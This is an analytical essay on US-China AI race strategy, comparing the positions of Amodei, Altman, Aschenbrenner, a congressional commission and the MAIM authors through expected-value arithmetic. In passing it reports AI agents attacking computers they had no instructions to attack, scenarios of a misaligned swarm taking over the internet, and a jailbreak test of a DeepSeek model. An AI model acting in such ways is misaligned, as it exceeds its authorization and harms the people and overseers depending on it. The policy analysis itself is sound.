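None of the six ranks authoritarian victory against catastrophe, and someone confident that democracies can keep control of their AI doesn't need to. Amodei's critics in the AI safety community dispute that confidence above all.

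### Altman's two futures and Amodei's entente

In a July 2024 article in The Washington Post, Altman wrote that AI had only two possible futures. In one, the United States and its allies develop AI and spread its benefits, and in the other, authoritarian governments use it to cement and expand their power. He called for tighter security at AI companies, more data centers and power plants, clear rules on exporting the technology, and new international institutions to set norms for it.

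Altman offers a choice between an outcome worth 1 and an outcome worth v, and leaves out the one worth 0. Anyone who puts v even slightly below 1 has to agree with him. The argument is easy to accept because he omits the possibilities that a democratic project loses control of its AI and that both sides slow down. It also made a good slogan, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives promoted the same story to politicians. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War".

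Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published three months after Altman's article, is mostly about the good that AI could do in medicine and economic development. Amodei is less optimistic about peace and government, because he sees no strong reason to think AI will favor democracy by itself. He proposes an entente, a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would then use AI for military superiority while sharing the benefits of AI with any country that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, and eventually they would do better by giving up the contest and taking the same deal. Amodei hopes this might produce an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had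 the upper hand.

The same month, Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, called the plan fundamentally flawed "irrespective of one's ethical or geopolitical preferences" in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He argued that developers are much closer to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, than to knowing how to control it. In an ordinary arms race the winner ends up better off than the loser, but he called this one a suicide race because both sides would lose as soon as either built AGI. He wanted the United States and China each to impose safety standards on its own companies, for its own protection, and to keep developing useful but limited AI tools. The two countries could then press everyone else to do the same.

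If Tegmark is right about control, no value of v justifies the entente. A country that cannot control its AI does not avert an authoritarian victory by building it first, and China would not gain a victory that way either. His argument depends on that premise, which the entente's supporters reject. Amodei writes in his November 2026 essay that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that he has to believe it because Anthropic's strategy would otherwise make no sense.

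Tegmark's remedy works if each government believes that AGI would be uncontrollable, because then neither wants to build it. But a government that thinks it has even a fair chance of controlling AGI may be tempted to build it, particularly if it expects its rival to hold back.

### Chips as the source of the lead

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a low price. Many commentators concluded that American restrictions on chip sales had failed, but Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the restrictions now mattered more. He told ChinaTalk that his picture had changed only modestly. Three to five American companies had been able to build models at or near the frontier, and now one Chinese company could as well.

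Amodei argued that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips. If China could get them, both it and the United States would have such AI, and he did not expect the balance to last. China could put more of its talent and money into military uses, and it has a larger industrial base, so equality in AI might lead to Chinese superiority in everything else. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. Because AI can help build better AI, they might be able to turn a temporary lead into a durable one.

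A reader of *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a forum post about the essay, objected that China and several other countries would be able to steal the first such models almost immediately. Export controls don't prevent such theft, but a stolen model still needs chips to run on. A country with few chips can run fewer copies, so theft would reduce the advantage but not eliminate it. Amodei's later proposals call for stronger security at AI companies.

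Unlike the rest of the entente, export controls lengthen a country's lead by slowing its rival rather than by speeding up its own AI development, so they don't reduce the time for safety work. Suppose that chip controls lower the probability of authoritarian victory by 10 percentage points and leave the probability of catastrophe unchanged. The break-even value is then 1, and anyone who prefers success to a Chinese victory should support the controls. People who want a long pause can therefore agree with Amodei about chips. The main drawbacks of the controls are the hostility they cause and the temptation for China to act before it falls too far behind, a danger Bauschard also raises.

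### The governments and companies on Amodei's list

Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, divides the dangers of powerful AI into five groups: AI systems turning against people, terrorists or other individuals using AI for mass destruction, a government or company using it to seize power, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of rapid change. He thinks misalignment has "a measurable probability of happening", but denies that theory alone can show it to be inevitable or even probable. He writes that "our odds are good" if people act carefully.

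Amodei ranks the actors he worries could seize power. The CCP comes first, because China is second only to the United States in AI and already runs a surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come second, since a government could turn the same tools on its own citizens. Undemocratic countries with large data centers are third, followed by companies like his own, which he calls the "next tier of risk" in a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The same piece also quotes him as writing that AI in the hands of an authoritarian government "terrifies" him.

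Amodei's list ranks possible tyrants by how much they worry him and doesn't compare tyranny with extinction. He puts democracies second, so he does not believe they are simply good. This weakens a common complaint about the entente, which the magazine Current Affairs makes when it accuses him of a simplistic view of the world in which good democracies must stop bad autocracies. He proposes that democracies use AI for defense in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. An elected government might not observe that limit in a crisis, and the magazine fairly notes that Amodei supplies AI to the American military while warning about the power it gives.

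The same essay, also known on the Effective Altruism Forum as *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, makes a more serious objection. Amodei concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer from AI-enabled repression by the CCP. The essay argues that authoritarianism is therefore an internal characteristic of a country and "does not mean the country poses a threat to others".

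Repression at home does not logically imply aggression abroad, since a brutal government can be cautious in its foreign policy and a democracy can start wars. The case for the entente therefore needs a separate reason to expect aggression. Anthropic has offered some reasons, accusing the CCP of hacking governments and companies around the world and of exporting surveillance technology that helps other autocrats stifle dissent. Both accusations concern harm beyond China's borders, so they answer the claim that Chinese repression is purely a domestic matter, but they fall far short of evidence that China would try to rule other countries if it could.

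Domestic repression also affects v less than Amodei's language might suggest. If the CCP would govern China in either case, it would repress its citizens in the success outcome too. Repression should therefore lower v only to the extent that Chinese dominance would make it harsher or longer.

In his January essay, Amodei thought stopping AI was impossible because authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped. But if democracies slowed the autocracies by denying them chips for a few years, they would have time to build AI more carefully, an idea he would turn into a rule eight months later. The alliance remained central in his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes as a plan for like-minded democracies to wall themselves off from autocracies through supply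 chains and export controls. By then Amodei was writing about fully autonomous drone armies, and he presented the state both as a legitimate protector and as a possible instrument of tyranny.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In May 2026, between those two essays, Anthropic published its *2028* paper on how the competition might look two years later. It divides the contest into four parts: which countries have the most capable models, which use AI best at home, which supply it to the rest of the world, and which remain politically stable during the economic upheaval. Anthropic considers model capability the most important, but it thinks China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply.

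In the good scenario, Washington closes the gaps in its export controls and stops Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models. Abilities that appear in the United States in 2028 do not reach China for another 12 to 24 months. Allies and scientific talent gather around the United States, which extends its lead, and Washington has more leverage to make Beijing cooperate.

In the bad scenario, Washington does not close the gaps, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China integrates AI into its army and economy faster than its competitors, its hackers get into infrastructure in most countries, and cheap Chinese data centers spread through poorer countries.

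Anthropic's introduction to the paper calls the bad scenario, in which China catches up with America and may overtake it, an "authoritarian triumph". The detailed version is much milder, with a gap of a few months, close to the one Anthropic reported for May 2026. China has more influence and better cyberweapons, but it does not dominate the United States, and the situation is still reversible. Someone who valued permanent Chinese rule at 0.2 could reasonably value this outcome at 0.8. At that value, a policy that cut the probability of this scenario by 20 percentage points would be worthwhile only if it added less than 4 points of catastrophe risk.

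Anthropic also argues that a lead would improve safety. If American and Chinese companies are nearly even, they will feel pressure to release models without proper precautions, and governments will hesitate to regulate them for fear of falling behind. A long lead would relieve some of that pressure. If so, it would lower the risks of both authoritarian victory and catastrophe, as Aschenbrenner also believes. *Racing to the Precipice* gives some theoretical support, since in one version of its model the leading team takes fewer risks as its advantage grows. But American companies can be weeks or months apart, and a lead over China would not relieve the pressure between them. That would require an agreement among them or a law that covers them.

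The company expects to negotiate with China after securing the lead. It calls a lead "a fundamental prerequisite" for getting favorable terms from authoritarian states, and says safety talks are most likely to succeed when the American advantage is large. But it also denies that the race has a finish line, which complicates this plan because democracies would never reach a point where they could safely give up the lead. They would have to make up any months lost to caution or enter the next negotiation in a weaker position.

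### Slowing down by no more than the lead

The September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* shows most clearly how Amodei would trade one danger against the other. He proposes three steps. Each leading company would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could, if developers used it well, greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

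On the second step, Amodei says that any slowdown in democracies is "limited by the lead" that their companies have over authoritarian regimes (quoted in Shultz 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If they slow down by more than that, he says, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead and create "significant national security risk".

Up to that limit, the rule gives no information about v. In Amodei's view, China stays behind while Americans use up their lead, so racing would prevent no authoritarian victories and would add some risk of catastrophe. Under those conditions, anyone who prefers success to catastrophe should slow down, even someone who thinks Chinese rule would be worse than extinction.

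Amodei's refusal to slow further is more informative. Suppose that another year of slowing, after the lead has gone, would raise the probability of authoritarian victory by 20 percentage points and cut the risk of catastrophe from American projects by 8. If nothing else changed, refusing the extra year would make sense only if v were below 1 − 8/20, or 0.6. But Amodei expects the Chinese projects that pull ahead to carry alignment risks of their own. If those risks add back 6 of the 8 points, the extra year reduces the total risk of catastrophe by only 2 points, and the break-even value of v rises to 0.9. If they add back all 8, the extra year doesn't reduce the total risk at all, and any preference for success over a Chinese victory is enough to reject it.

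So Amodei can support the lead rule without taking a dark view of Chinese rule, if he is right that Chinese developers would be careless. Shultz says Amodei implies without evidence that people in China are unconcerned about misalignment, and also disputes that American companies are "carefully preventing" it, given how many incidents they have disclosed.

Anthropic's *2028* paper reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites a US government test that used a common technique for getting around safeguards, in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for American models. These figures mostly concern misuse by people, though, and a model that refuses to help criminals may still pursue aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic also acknowledges that growing numbers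 of Chinese researchers worry about safety. On the American side, Amodei describes in his essay a swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked computers it had no instructions to attack, and he admits to milder incidents at Anthropic.

Shultz's objection to Amodei's wording is fair, but Amodei's argument can still hold because it doesn't require Chinese developers to be worse than American ones. If a leading Chinese project would be about as dangerous as a hurried American one, Americans would gain little safety by letting the Chinese project take the lead.

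A larger problem is the length of the lead. Amodei estimates that it is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, while the slowdown he hopes for lasts a year or two. Even a 12-month lead would only just cover a one-year slowdown. Using up the whole lead would also leave the two countries level, which is worse than the bad scenario in Anthropic's paper, where companies cut corners because a rival is close behind. A prudent government would slow down by several months less than its lead.

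Amodei proposes to lengthen the lead. Besides the chip controls, he asks Washington to stop chip smuggling and the remote use of data centers abroad, and to act against Chinese companies that train on American models' outputs. In a passage quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), he predicts that these measures would widen the American lead significantly "over the next 3-5 years". But he wants to slow down because he fears that a misaligned swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, so the slowdown has to begin before most of the additional lead exists.

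Other writers object to the limit from both sides. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks Trump was right that winning matters most and opposes any slowdown. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), from the conservative research institute AEI, accepts that the United States has room to slow but insists on restraint from China in return. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, measures the American lead by computing power, which makes it look much longer than a few months. The disagreement over Amodei's rule is thus largely about how long the lead is, so someone could change sides without changing their view of China.

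In a reply from the AI Futures Project, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than any lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland says the United States should resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China".

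That fallback is nearly the same as Amodei's rule, so the two agree about what the United States should do if China will not slow down. They disagree about when to find out whether it will. Amodei wants to build a lead and negotiate from it, while Lifland would use some of the existing lead to start negotiations. This difference comes from a disagreement about how quickly extra time makes AI safer. Amodei's position depends on the first year or two of extra time removing most of the danger. If it removes only a little, the United States will use up its lead while the risk is still high and will still have to choose between catastrophe and a Chinese victory.

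By Lifland's estimates, the steps Anthropic has taken would also use up little of the lead. In his second pacing essay, Amodei suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors. In Lifland's model, doing this for every improvement from January 2027 would delay AI able to do nearly all office work by about 3.5 to 5 months, a substantial part of a lead of 6 to 12 months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would delay that milestone by about four weeks if it lasted throughout the period of rapid progress. Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run delays dangerous abilities by 2 or 3 days in the model, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The United States could slow down considerably more before it reached Amodei's limit, so fear of China alone can't explain why companies have slowed so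 little.

### The promise to stop

In the same November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This promise looks like a concession that catastrophe would be worse than a Chinese victory, but that depends on who would be unable to build AI safely.

If nobody could control the AI, the case for stopping wouldn't depend on whether authoritarian victory is worse than catastrophe. China would lose control of its AI just as the United States would, so there would be no authoritarian victory to prevent. Someone who put v at −10 could therefore make the same promise to stop.

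The promise would be more informative if Amodei had said how much danger would make him stop. Suppose that whoever builds powerful AI first runs a risk p of catastrophe. If the United States stops, there is an even chance that China stops too and success comes later by a safer route, and an even chance that China builds the AI and runs the same risk. Let success be worth 1, catastrophe 0, and a Chinese victory v. Building is then worth 1 − p. Stopping is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − p) × v, because China goes ahead in half the cases and wins only if it keeps control of the AI. Someone should switch from building to stopping at the risk that makes these two values equal.

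| Value of authoritarian victory (v) | Stop when the risk of catastrophe exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −1 | 67% |

The percentages depend on the invented even chance that China would stop. If China were certain to continue, a person with v below 1 would never stop at any risk short of 100 per cent, because stopping would leave the danger in place and let someone else win. The table also shows how differently people can interpret "safely". A person who would stop at a 10 per cent risk and a person who would continue at 60 per cent can both promise to stop if AI can't be built safely, though their views of Chinese rule may differ widely.

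The promise also covers only Anthropic, which might refuse to take part in something dangerous whatever it thought about China. The decision that depends on v is the whole country's, and Amodei has said less about that.

A week after the essay, Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that Amodei would support a pause as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. Amodei still warned against the United States delaying alone. Either his November objection was mostly to pausing alone, or he had since softened it. A verified freeze removes the danger that an authoritarian state builds AI first, but it still postpones the benefits of AI, which he had given as a separate reason against pausing.

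We can infer little about v even from this. A freeze that held would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and if it kept the United States ahead it would also reduce the risk of authoritarian victory, so someone with almost any view of Chinese rule could support it. Support for an agreement that let China catch up would be better evidence. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that preferred a mutual pause to a mutual race against an equal rival would have to put v above −1. Amodei has not said whether he would accept a freeze that left the two countries equal.

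His published statements are consistent with a v anywhere from well below zero to about 0.9. He is much more definite about probabilities. He has to believe that development at full speed is seriously dangerous, that a year or two of care would remove most of the danger, and that China would move ahead soon after the American lead ran out. If those estimates are right, people who disagree deeply about how bad Chinese rule would be all have reason to support his policy. If Lifland is right that safety needs many more years, the policy is no longer safe for any of them, and they need to take a view on v.

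### Whether China would accept the terms

Amodei's third step needs China's agreement, and Beijing's first reaction was discouraging. The Foreign Ministry called his warning "fearmongering", according to Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), published while Trump and Xi were preparing to meet in Washington. According to Stan, the commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in ...".

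Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, counted 12 mentions of China in the essay and collected criticisms from Chinese specialists. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, pointed out that Amodei accepts the need for Chinese cooperation while trying to deprive China of chips and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese companies' freely available models. Critics in the United States, including Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also mention Anthropic's commercial position.

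A party newspaper has a motive to attack restrictions on Chinese companies, and Anthropic's interest in weaker competition doesn't make Amodei's argument wrong. Xiang's complaint is harder to dismiss. Amodei could answer that pressure and negotiation often go together, and that China would have more reason to sign an agreement if it had no prospect of catching up. That would work only if China believed signing would leave it better off than continuing to compete.

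alesziegler, in *alesziegler's quick takes*, a forum post, doubts that it would. Chinese leaders know that their country was behind in almost everything in 1990 and now leads in several technologies, so they have little reason to accept permanent inferiority in this one. The post considers two outcomes much more likely: a continuing race with a few agreed rules, or a ceiling on AI capabilities that is the same for both countries. The agreements of autumn 2026 fit the first of these. China has agreed to exchange alerts about AI incidents, and Bessent has promised talks on testing, but neither arrangement requires China to stay behind.

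The 2024 entente proposal at least offered adversaries a share of AI's benefits if they gave up the contest. The *2028* paper explains at length how democracies can gain leverage over Beijing and names AI governance, strategic competition and trade as areas where they might use it, but it doesn't specify what China would receive. That omission makes a deal less likely and the strategy riskier. A plan to widen the lead during the years when AI matters most gives Chinese leaders more reason to fear an American victory and to take risks to catch up, which would shrink the lead that Amodei wants to use for safety work.

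## The case for a government AI project

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, four months before Amodei proposed his entente. Both want democracies to build a lead over China and use it to bargain, but Aschenbrenner doesn't trust private companies to hold that lead. He expects the US government to take charge of superintelligence, much as it took charge of the atomic bomb, and he thinks it should. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress recommended such a program.

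### From a decisive advantage to a state project

Aschenbrenner begins by claiming that a lead of a year or more on superintelligence would let one country overpower any other, and that a dictator with such power could make his rule permanent. These claims would call for an American race only if China had some chance of building superintelligence first, so in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of the series, Aschenbrenner argues that China has a good chance.

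He thought China could catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing from it. Huawei's AI chip offered perhaps a half to a third of the performance of Nvidia's for the same money, but making chips accounts for only a small part of the cost of a data center, so China could manage with worse chips. The scarce resource for the largest clusters of chips would be electricity, around 100 gigawatts, and in a decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. America's better algorithms might give it as much of an advantage as a cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. But he considered American companies so badly guarded that China could steal the algorithms, or steal a finished model and use it for AI research. If the Chinese project then proceeded less cautiously, it could overtake the American one.

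Chinese spying is also a large part of Aschenbrenner's case for putting the state in charge. In *The Project*, the fourth part of *Situational Awareness*, he calls it "an insane proposition" that the US government would let a startup develop superintelligence. He argues that no company can keep out a determined intelligence service without the vetting, monitoring and guarded sites a government can provide. He also fears that a chief executive in sole control of superintelligence could overthrow the government. He doubts that competing companies would agree to give up part of a national lead for safety, whereas a single project could delay a training run by three months if its safety measurements looked ambiguous.

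In the project he has in mind, the government might deal with AI companies as the Pentagon deals with Boeing, rather than nationalize them. The leading labs might merge more or less voluntarily, with Congress paying for chips and power. Companies would develop civilian uses once the dangerous period had passed. He describes his main claim as a forecast that some such project will exist by 2027 or 2028, whether anyone likes it or not. But he also calls the project the only sane option, so he is recommending it too.

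His trust in American institutions is hard to reconcile with his account of dictatorship. He mentions generals who refuse illegal orders as one restraint on a government. But he thinks a tyranny could last forever because robot soldiers would never refuse an order. An American president would have robot soldiers too. He would involve Congress and suggests Senate confirmation for key officials. That is more oversight than the original Manhattan Project had, but it would have to restrain a president who no longer needed the army's consent.

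### Why Aschenbrenner expects a treaty to fail

Aschenbrenner thinks it is "fanciful" to hope that the United States and China will avoid a race by signing a treaty to slow down. He reasons that a government will take the dangers seriously only once it believes that superintelligence is close, and that it will then also believe that falling a few months behind could leave it behind for good. So by the time both governments want a treaty, both will also have a strong reason to cheat. One could secretly start a crash program, and the other might notice too late to catch up.

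He contrasts this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union made deep cuts but kept thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. If they had cut to zero, a cheater with a small arsenal could have threatened everyone. He thinks limits on AI would be more like cutting to zero. He also cites the naval limits after the First World War as disarmament that made a fast-changing situation less stable.

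The argument works best for the period he is most worried about, when AI can already do AI research and every month counts. It is weaker for an agreement reached earlier. A government would struggle to hide a cluster that draws 100 gigawatts, whereas a nuclear warhead fits in a truck. But algorithms are much easier to hide than clusters, and he credits them with at least half of AI progress, so inspectors who counted only chips and power stations could miss much of that progress.

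He too relies on an agreement, but only once the United States is clearly going to win. It would then offer China and other adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee of noninterference. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept rules on safety. His models are Atoms for Peace, under which the United States helped other countries with civilian nuclear power, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He expects the deal to hold because American power would back it, and he rules out a deal between equals.

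### How bad Aschenbrenner thinks defeat would be

Two of his sentences come close to ranking a Chinese victory below catastrophe. One is "we risk it all", which could refer to freedom or to human survival. The other is in *Parting Thoughts*, the closing part of the series: "The torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first." That sentence identifies liberty as what would be lost, but a world without liberty still has people in it, and someone could believe the sentence and put v, the value of authoritarian victory, at 0.3 or at −3. He is also more confident there than when he conceded earlier that the CCP might behave responsibly abroad even with superintelligence.

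That concession affects the arithmetic, because v must be an average over the different things a victorious China might do. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that it leaves other countries alone, in a world worth 0.8, and an 80 per cent chance that it dominates them, in a world worth d. Then v = 0.16 + 0.8d, which is below zero only if d is below −0.2. Anyone who allows that China might show restraint must therefore take a darker view of Chinese domination to conclude that defeat is worse than catastrophe.

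Other passages are evidence against that conclusion. Aschenbrenner writes that, "on the historical view", the greatest existential risk from AGI is that it will produce new means of mass death. If he counts permanent dictatorship as an existential risk, he apparently considers it a smaller one, though he may mean only that it is less likely. He ends *Parting Thoughts* by asking whether the free world will prevail, whether people will tame superintelligence and whether humanity will escape self-destruction, without ranking the three by importance.

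Aschenbrenner's willingness to delay is better evidence, because it sets a lower limit on v, just as support for racing sets an upper limit. Suppose the United States is two years ahead, and a six-month delay would cut the risk of catastrophe by 6 percentage points but raise the risk of Chinese victory by 3. The delay is worthwhile only for someone who puts v above 1 − 6/3, or −1. If it raised the risk of Chinese victory by 6 points, v would have to be above 0, and at 12 points, above 0.5. The United States would still have an 18-month lead after the delay, so Aschenbrenner probably thinks the risk of Chinese victory would rise only slightly. His willingness therefore rules out only very low values of v. With a two-month lead, he expects the United States to race without any margin for safety, but he presents this as a disaster to avoid.

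The guarantee of noninterference would leave the CCP governing about a sixth of humanity, possibly forever, since even a modest share of the new technology could help it police its citizens. If he thought life under permanent CCP rule was worse than death, he would be leaving 1.4 billion people to that fate just when America had the power to prevent it. He has another motive for the offer, to keep a desperate China from attacking, but the offer fits more naturally with the view that a Chinese victory would be terrible because it would subject the rest of the world to CCP rule.

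His policy doesn't depend on a low v either. He rejects a pause because he thinks that China would carry on and that American leadership is the only realistic path to safe AGI. If he is right, a large American lead reduces both dangers, and anyone who prefers success to a Chinese victory should agree with him.

Suppose he is wrong about that, and racing adds some risk. According to a forum commenter, he put the chance of AI doom at 5 per cent in 2023, though that figure may leave out war and engineered plagues, which worry him a great deal. If 5 per cent is the whole risk under racing, racing can add at most 5 points. The break-even value would drop below zero only if racing averted fewer than 5 points of victory risk, and he clearly believes much more than that is at stake. So he can dismiss a pause, call the dangers of AI "manageable" and still regard human extinction as far worse than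 a world run from Beijing.

However, if people adopt his policy without his probabilities and accept the 35 percentage points of added catastrophe risk in the AI Futures Project's example, they have to consider a Chinese victory worse than catastrophe unless racing lowers the risk of that victory by at least 35 points.

### The commission's "Manhattan Project-like program"

Aschenbrenner was writing for a receptive audience in Washington. According to Transformer, policy circles there took up the ideas after ChatGPT's release that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance.

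Congress set up the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. To carry this out, the commission proposed multiyear contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the secretary of defense to assign AI supplies a "DX" rating, which would give them top national priority.

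The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain, which "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equaled people would meet the first part of this definition but not the second, so nobody could be sure when a national crash program with this goal had succeeded.

The commission's evidence, in the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), mostly concerns American strength. The commission found that the United States led in advanced chips, computing power and AI models. It quoted an estimate that Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors, and the view of Alibaba's chairman that Chinese AI companies were at least two years behind American ones. It also described China's heavy spending, its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and its army's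 interest in autonomous weapons. These are good reasons to expect strong competition, but they don't show that China was trying to build AGI. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. A journalist who searched the 793-page report found AGI mentioned only where the commission recommended that the United States race to build it.

A defender of the commission could answer that Beijing would be unlikely to announce such a project, and that a prudent government prepares for what a rival could do as well as for what it has said. Critics reply that nothing is more likely to persuade Beijing to start one than a public American crash program. Both points are reasonable, and together they favor quiet preparation, such as better security at AI companies, over a program publicly framed as a race.

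The recommendation barely addresses catastrophe, and neither of its two proposed measures concerns keeping control of AGI. The chapter covers AI safety mostly as a subject of diplomacy, recording which talks China had joined and which military commitments it had avoided. The commission notes that AI in military decision-making could speed up a crisis, but it doesn't ask whether a race to AGI would make that worse, or whether the winner could control what it had built.

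The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's recommendation leaves out catastrophe, so, like Trump's refusal to slow down, it needs no ranking of outcomes. But the commission's own evidence makes the benefit look small, because a country with such a lead may not need a crash program to stay ahead. If the program averted 2 points of victory risk and added 3 points of catastrophe risk, the break-even value of v would be −0.5. The commission gave no sign of believing that a Chinese victory would be that bad. In its *2025 Report to Congress* (2025), it wrote that a world order dominated by China would be "less stable, less secure, less prosperous, and less free". This compares such an order with the present one, and it puts v below 1 but not anywhere near zero.

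*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a more recent paper for the commission, also gives a different picture of China's aims. It reports that Chinese labs have come close to the frontier despite having fewer chips, which supports Aschenbrenner's claim that China can compete. But Beijing uses "general AI" to mean broadly capable systems for factories, services and research, and its strategy is to spread cheap, freely available models through the economy and improve them with data from their use. Luong leaves open whether China prefers this approach or has adapted to a shortage of chips. If the aim is widespread use, an American program to reach AGI first would not counter it. If superintelligence is decisive, however, China might be making a mistake that it could still correct.

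### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) accepts most of Aschenbrenner's fears but rejects his remedy. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who had placed the "AI War" advertisement less than two months earlier.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider a government that sees a rival closing in on superintelligence. A rival that kept control of it could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control would put everyone in danger. The government therefore has reason to stop the project without having to decide which outcome would be worse. They expect the government to begin with espionage and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centers as a last resort. Since each great power can do this to the others, none can count on achieving dominance through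 superintelligence. They call this stalemate Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They would add strict controls to keep chips and dangerous models from terrorists, and they want the United States to keep competing in chipmaking and military technology.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a Manhattan Project for AGI would fail because rivals could see its enormous facilities and would try to stop it. Aschenbrenner also expects hostility, and writes that the incentives for first strikes will initially be "tremendous", but he wants the government to protect its data centers and win quickly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang see a data center that nobody can attack as a problem, because the peace they describe depends on every side's projects being vulnerable.

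People can support threatening sabotage without setting v low or being willing to risk anything to stop a Chinese victory. Suppose a Chinese project, left alone, has a 30 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and otherwise ends in Chinese victory. Leaving it alone is then worth 0.7v. If sabotage has a 90 per cent chance of preserving a standoff worth 0.8 and a 10 per cent chance of starting a war worth 0.2, it is worth 0.74. Sabotage is then better even for someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be as good as success. If the risk of catastrophe is only 5 per cent, leaving the project alone is worth 0.95v, and sabotage is better only for those who put v below about 0.78, which is still a moderate view.

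The scheme's weak point is its trigger, because nobody has agreed on what a bid for superintelligence looks like. Nuclear deterrence concerns an unmistakable event, the launch of missiles. AI companies already use their models to help build better ones, so a nervous government could mistake ordinary commercial progress for the start of a bid. A strike might also gain only a few months if the rival had copies of its models elsewhere. A government that expected sabotage would have a motive to hide or bury its data centers, which would make inspection harder.

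### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman respond to people who argue for a race on the assumptions that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. They claim that the same assumptions imply that racing is extremely dangerous. A government that expects a rival's success to leave it defenseless has a strong reason to attack first. Two governments that both believe this will hurry, which makes them more likely to lose control of what they build. If one of them succeeds, a few officials or executives will hold power that no democratic institution was designed to restrain.

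Aschenbrenner accepts much of this and argues that the United States needs a large lead. With a two-year lead, it could take its time over safety and then offer China terms. But a large lead does more to prevent loss of control than to prevent war, because the further ahead America gets, the more China has to fear and the less it can expect to gain by waiting. His proposed offer of noninterference is meant to calm that fear, but China would have to trust a country capable of disarming it. Aschenbrenner himself has written that anyone with such power would find it hard to resist using it, which gives Chinese leaders good reason to doubt the promise.

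The trap also depends on both governments understanding what is at stake. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought the CCP had not yet recognized the importance of AGI, and a country might race safely against a rival that hadn't. But a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project, debated in Congress, would alert the CCP.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, where each races only because it fears the other will, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, where each races regardless. They therefore think the countries could cooperate, with each checking that the other has no superintelligence project.

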